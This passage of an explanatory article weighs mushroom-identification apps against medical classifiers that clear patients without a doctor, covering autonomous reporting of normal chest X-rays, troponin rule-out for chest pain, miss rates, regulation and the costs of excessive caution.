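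Others think apps can help people learn to identify mushrooms. iDNES.cz distinguishes between asking what a mushroom could be and asking whether it is safe to eat. An app can help with the first by suggesting a few names, which a beginner can then look up in a field guide and compare with similar species. Inita Daniele, a mycologist at the Latvian natural history museum, says in bb.lv's *Искусственный интеллект при определении грибов* (2026) that apps can narrow the choice but can't guarantee that a mushroom is edible, because some species can be told apart only under a microscope or by their DNA.

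Vorderbruggen (2026), a foraging writer, is more positive in *Mushrooming Easier*. He puts little trust in apps that identify plants, but he thinks mushroom apps have become surprisingly good and are useful alongside other resources. Quesma's results partly support him. Gemini 3.8 Flash's first guess was the correct species for 65% of the photographs, and its five guesses included the correct species for 85%. A list that usually contains the right species is a good starting point for someone who has a field guide and does not plan to eat the mushroom.

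Showing all five names would also be safer than showing one. An app could tell the user to leave the mushroom alone if any of the five species is poisonous, even when the first is edible. This would catch some of the death caps that a model misidentifies as grisettes, but it would also reject more edible mushrooms. Quesma published every model's answers, so a developer could calculate how many of these death caps the rule would catch. The rule would miss a poisonous mushroom if all five suggested species were edible.

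Poison centres could also use these identifiers. When someone has already eaten a mushroom and no mycologist is available, a list that includes the death cap could prompt doctors to start treatment before the liver begins to fail. That benefit justifies the risk of an unnecessary night in hospital. But a list of harmless species can't rule out poisoning. For 15% of the photographs, the correct species wasn't among the best model's five guesses, so a doctor who sent a patient home because all five were harmless could be making a false-edible error. Dimitrova and colleagues also reject the use of apps to rule out poisoning.

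## How does medicine let a classifier clear patients without a doctor?

When a hospital reports that a scan is normal or sends a patient home, it makes the same kind of decision as an app that calls a mushroom edible. Missing a disease is like a false-edible error, and keeping a healthy patient for more tests is like throwing away a good mushroom. European certifiers have approved software that makes some of these decisions without a doctor checking them.

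Medical studies usually report *sensitivity*, the share of abnormal cases that a test detects. A sensitivity of 99% means a miss rate of 1%. *Specificity* is the share of normal cases that the test labels as normal.

### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Many chest X-rays are normal, so a program that reported those by itself would save radiologists a lot of work.

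Such a program is a classifier that abstains. It answers either "normal" or "ask a radiologist". A mushroom app could sensibly offer only "poisonous" and "ask an expert", because nobody can verify a risk as low as one in a million. Hospitals can let a program answer "normal" because they accept a much higher risk, which a study of ordinary size can check.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested one of these programs, ChestLink from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, on films of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists had labelled 1,100 of the films abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink caught 1,090 of the abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the normal ones (28%).

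It therefore cleared 130 films, of which ten, or one in 13, were abnormal. That risk is high despite a miss rate of only 0.9%, because most of the patients had abnormal films and the program cleared few of the normal ones. The ten misses were mostly mild, and only one was among the 617 films that the radiologists had labelled critical. In a news release quoted by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, Plesner said his group couldn't find a film on which the program had made "a major mistake".

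The hospitals' own radiology reports did much worse. They noted 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones, while ChestLink caught 99.8% of the critical ones. But ChestLink sent 91.5% of all the films to a radiologist, which made it easy to miss very few.

### The same number of misses, but worse ones

A second Danish study made a fairer comparison. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, used films from 1,961 patients, of which two radiologists had labelled 1,231 "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable". They adapted a commercial program to give each film a probability of being remarkable, then tried several thresholds. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

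| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films missed | Remarkable films among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 6.1% |

Going from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable films but adds about 11 misses. The next step clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses.

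The top row is also based on very little evidence. To guarantee a miss rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the Neyman-Pearson procedure needs at least 2,995 abnormal films, but this study had 1,231.

Plesner and colleagues then set the program to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 films. A radiologist graded the misses:

| Severity of the miss | Program | Radiology reports |
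|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

When its overall miss rate matched the radiologists', the program missed almost twice as many critical findings as they did. Plesner, quoted by HCPLive, attributes this to radiologists considering the patient's situation when they read a film, which the program doesn't do. He concludes that a program has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can replace one. In this study, the program's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level only when its sensitivity was at least 95.4%.

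### The same software in different places

The risk among cleared films depends heavily on who the patients are. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, collected 11 studies and reconstructed most of the error counts from published rates. The table shows five of them, together with a Finnish study of primary care, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022):

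| Patients | Films that were abnormal | Miss rate | Share of all films cleared | Abnormal among cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (2023 study) | 72% | 0.9% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital | 61% | 2.4% | 28.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Finnish primary care | 52% | 0.2% | 17.8% | 1 in 189 |
| Moscow screening | 45% | 0.1% | 54.8% | 1 in 1,088 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 3.8% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
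| India, several sites | 0.3% | 33% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |

The program in the Emirates missed four times the share of abnormal films that ChestLink missed in Denmark, yet a film it cleared was almost 100 times less likely to be abnormal. The Indian program missed one in three abnormal films and was still 99.9% accurate, because very few people in its data had an abnormal film.

Doctors often quote the *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared patients who are healthy, and it can mislead in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department sample in which a program had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for collapsed lungs. Only four of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the program missed one of them. A program that cleared all 346 patients would have scored 98.8%.

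The Finnish result is the most reassuring of the six. The program cleared 1,692 normal films and missed nine abnormal ones. Four of the nine showed a slightly enlarged heart, four a slight opacity in the lungs, and one a small collection of fluid.

Only the Moscow and Singapore studies followed films as they came in. The Moscow study is by far the larger, with 575,549 films, but its figures look too good because they include no false alarms. This suggests that the researchers counted every film the program didn't clear as abnormal. Vasilev was also the first author of that study. The review calls the technology ready for clinical use but rates the certainty of its evidence as low.

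The review also mixes two measures. The 28.0% it reports for ChestLink in Denmark is the share of *normal* films that ChestLink cleared. ChestLink cleared 8.5% of all films, well below the 15.0% at the bottom of the review's range.

### What regulators allow in 2026

ChestLink was the first program to receive a European CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays autonomously. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for doing the same with mammograms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. Its program may report clearly normal screening examinations on its own, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others.

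A CE mark lets a company sell the product, but national law can still forbid hospitals to use it without a doctor. UK regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, so Nash and colleagues consider autonomous reporting illegal there. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has tested ChestLink on about 20,000 films. According to Oxipit, it could clear 15% to 20% of them at a sensitivity of 99.9%, but Dutch law and the EU's AI Act still require a physician to validate each result.

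Vara argues instead that continuous monitoring provides the human oversight the Act will require. Its monitoring system sets the threshold at each site, tracks changes in equipment and daily results, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. This is a sensible precaution, but Vara's announcement gives no miss rate for the autonomous mode.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let software screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist since 2018, but no program seems to have FDA clearance to report chest X-rays without a radiologist. In June 2026, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but isn't approval, to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports. Radiologists still review the drafts, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026).

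Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, wants to go further and have radiologists read only the breast scans that a program flags. He says regulation is the obstacle. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* also quotes Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, who says AI-only reading would immediately kill patients. The Danish and Finnish studies don't support such a broad claim, at least for chest X-rays at a strict threshold, but they also don't show what happens to patients after a program clears them.

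### Chest pain in the emergency department

For chest pain, doctors have been more open about how much risk they will tolerate, and have tracked what happened to the patients they sent home. The main tool is a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

Shah, Anand and colleagues (2015) derived a troponin threshold from more than 6,000 patients in *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin I at presentation in patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*. They wanted at least 99.5% of the patients below it to have no heart attack at the time, and no heart attack or cardiac death in the next 30 days. A threshold of 5 nanograms per litre achieved 99.6%. About 61% of the patients who weren't having a heart attack on arrival fell below it.

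This target limits the risk among cleared patients, not the miss rate. It would be worthless in a group where only one patient in 200 was ill, because clearing everyone would meet it.

The target is close to what doctors say they accept. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed more than 1,000 emergency clinicians, most of whom wanted the risk of a serious cardiac event after discharge to be 1% or lower. An older study, *Missed Diagnoses of Acute Cardiac Ischemia in the Emergency Department* (Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2000), gives some idea of how doctors did without the newer tests. It found that American hospitals had mistakenly sent home 19 of 889 patients with heart attacks, a miss rate of 2.1%.

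Anand, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested the 5-nanogram threshold in a trial of 31,492 patients at seven Scottish hospitals, which switched to the new procedure at randomly chosen times. The share of patients sent home from the emergency department rose from 50% to 71%, and the average stay fell from 10.1 hours to 6.8. Within 30 days, 0.4% of patients had a heart attack or cardiac death under the old procedure and 0.3% under the new one. After statistical adjustment, though, the researchers couldn't rule out an increase larger than the 0.5 percentage points they had agreed to tolerate, so the trial, though encouraging, didn't prove the new procedure safe.

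A machine-learning version replaces the single threshold with a probability. In *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (2023), Doudesis, Lee and colleagues trained a model called CoDE-ACS on 10,038 patients. It combines troponin with details such as age, sex and the time since the pain began. They tested it on 10,286 patients from seven other groups. It classified 61% of them as low-risk on arrival, compared with 27% for fixed thresholds, with a similar negative predictive value. Of the patients it classified as low-risk, 0.1% died of heart disease within 30 days and 0.3% within a year. Doctors hadn't used the model to decide who went home, so the study didn't test the effects of using it that way.

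Neither method is meant to rule out every condition. Troponin takes time to rise, so patients whose pain has just begun need a second test. A torn aorta or a blood clot in the lungs can also cause chest pain and kill, and a low troponin doesn't exclude either. Doctors look for these separately, using the patient's history, an examination and, if necessary, a scan.

### How the mushroom task differs

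| | Normal X-rays | Chest pain | Mushroom app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tolerated risk? | Manufacturer and hospital, under a regulator | Researchers and doctors, openly | The developer, if anyone |
| Who takes the cases it doesn't clear? | A radiologist | The emergency department | An inspector, in some places |
| Does anyone follow up the cleared cases? | Only if the hospital arranges an audit | Yes, in the trials, for up to a year | Rarely |
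| How are rare, deadly conditions handled? | Researchers grade misses by severity | Doctors check for them separately | Usually no separate check |

The follow-up is the weakest part of the X-ray column. The Danish researchers compared the program with what radiologists could see on the film, so a film with a cancer too small to see would count as normal. A patient with a normal film can also still be ill. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

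Even "normal" has no agreed definition. Some studies exclude every old scar and others allow minor findings.

Once radiologists stop reading the cleared films, nobody notices the errors. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, of which ChestLink would clear about 3,500 to 4,600. To confirm with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of these were abnormal, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 without finding an error, which would cancel most of the time saved. A looser check would require reading fewer films and could still catch a sudden failure.

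### When caution does harm

A strict limit can also hurt patients. A patient the hospital won't clear may spend a night on a ward, or have a scan or a heart catheter with its own risks. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when a test does more harm than good. The reasoning is the same as for deciding whether to ask a mushroom expert, except that a medical test can itself harm the patient.

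Suppose that sending home a patient with a heart attack does 100 units of harm, and that further testing does half a unit of harm to each patient tested. Testing 1,000 patients who each have a 0.1% risk would prevent about 100 units of harm and cause 500. Patients with a risk below 0.5% are therefore better off at home. A hospital that sent patients home only if their risk was below one in a million would keep nearly everyone for testing, which would do more harm than it prevented.

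The usual reply is that a missed heart attack can be fatal, while most people recover from a needless test. That is a reason to count the missed heart attack more heavily, as the 100 units do, but not to ignore the harm of testing. A better reply is that the estimates are uncertain, so a hospital should loosen its limit only as far as trials like the Scottish one support.

For X-rays, the argument for automatic clearance is that it would reduce delay. If the 330,000 films waiting in the UK resembled those in the 2024 Danish study, a program set to 99.9% sensitivity would clear about 30,000, including roughly 170 abnormal ones. At 98.0%, it would clear about 69,000, including some 4,200 abnormal ones. The lower setting would remove another 39,000 films from the queue, but about one in ten of those would be abnormal. A patient with a false "normal" report may be worse off than one who is still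 waiting.

A hospital can also reduce the harm of delay without clearing anyone. At Leiden, the program's results can move suspicious films up the list so radiologists read them sooner, but radiologists still read every film.

A forager has much less to lose from caution, because leaving an edible mushroom in the wood doesn't leave a disease untreated. The argument that justifies tolerating a 0.5% risk for chest pain therefore gives almost no support for tolerating a similar risk when eating wild mushrooms.
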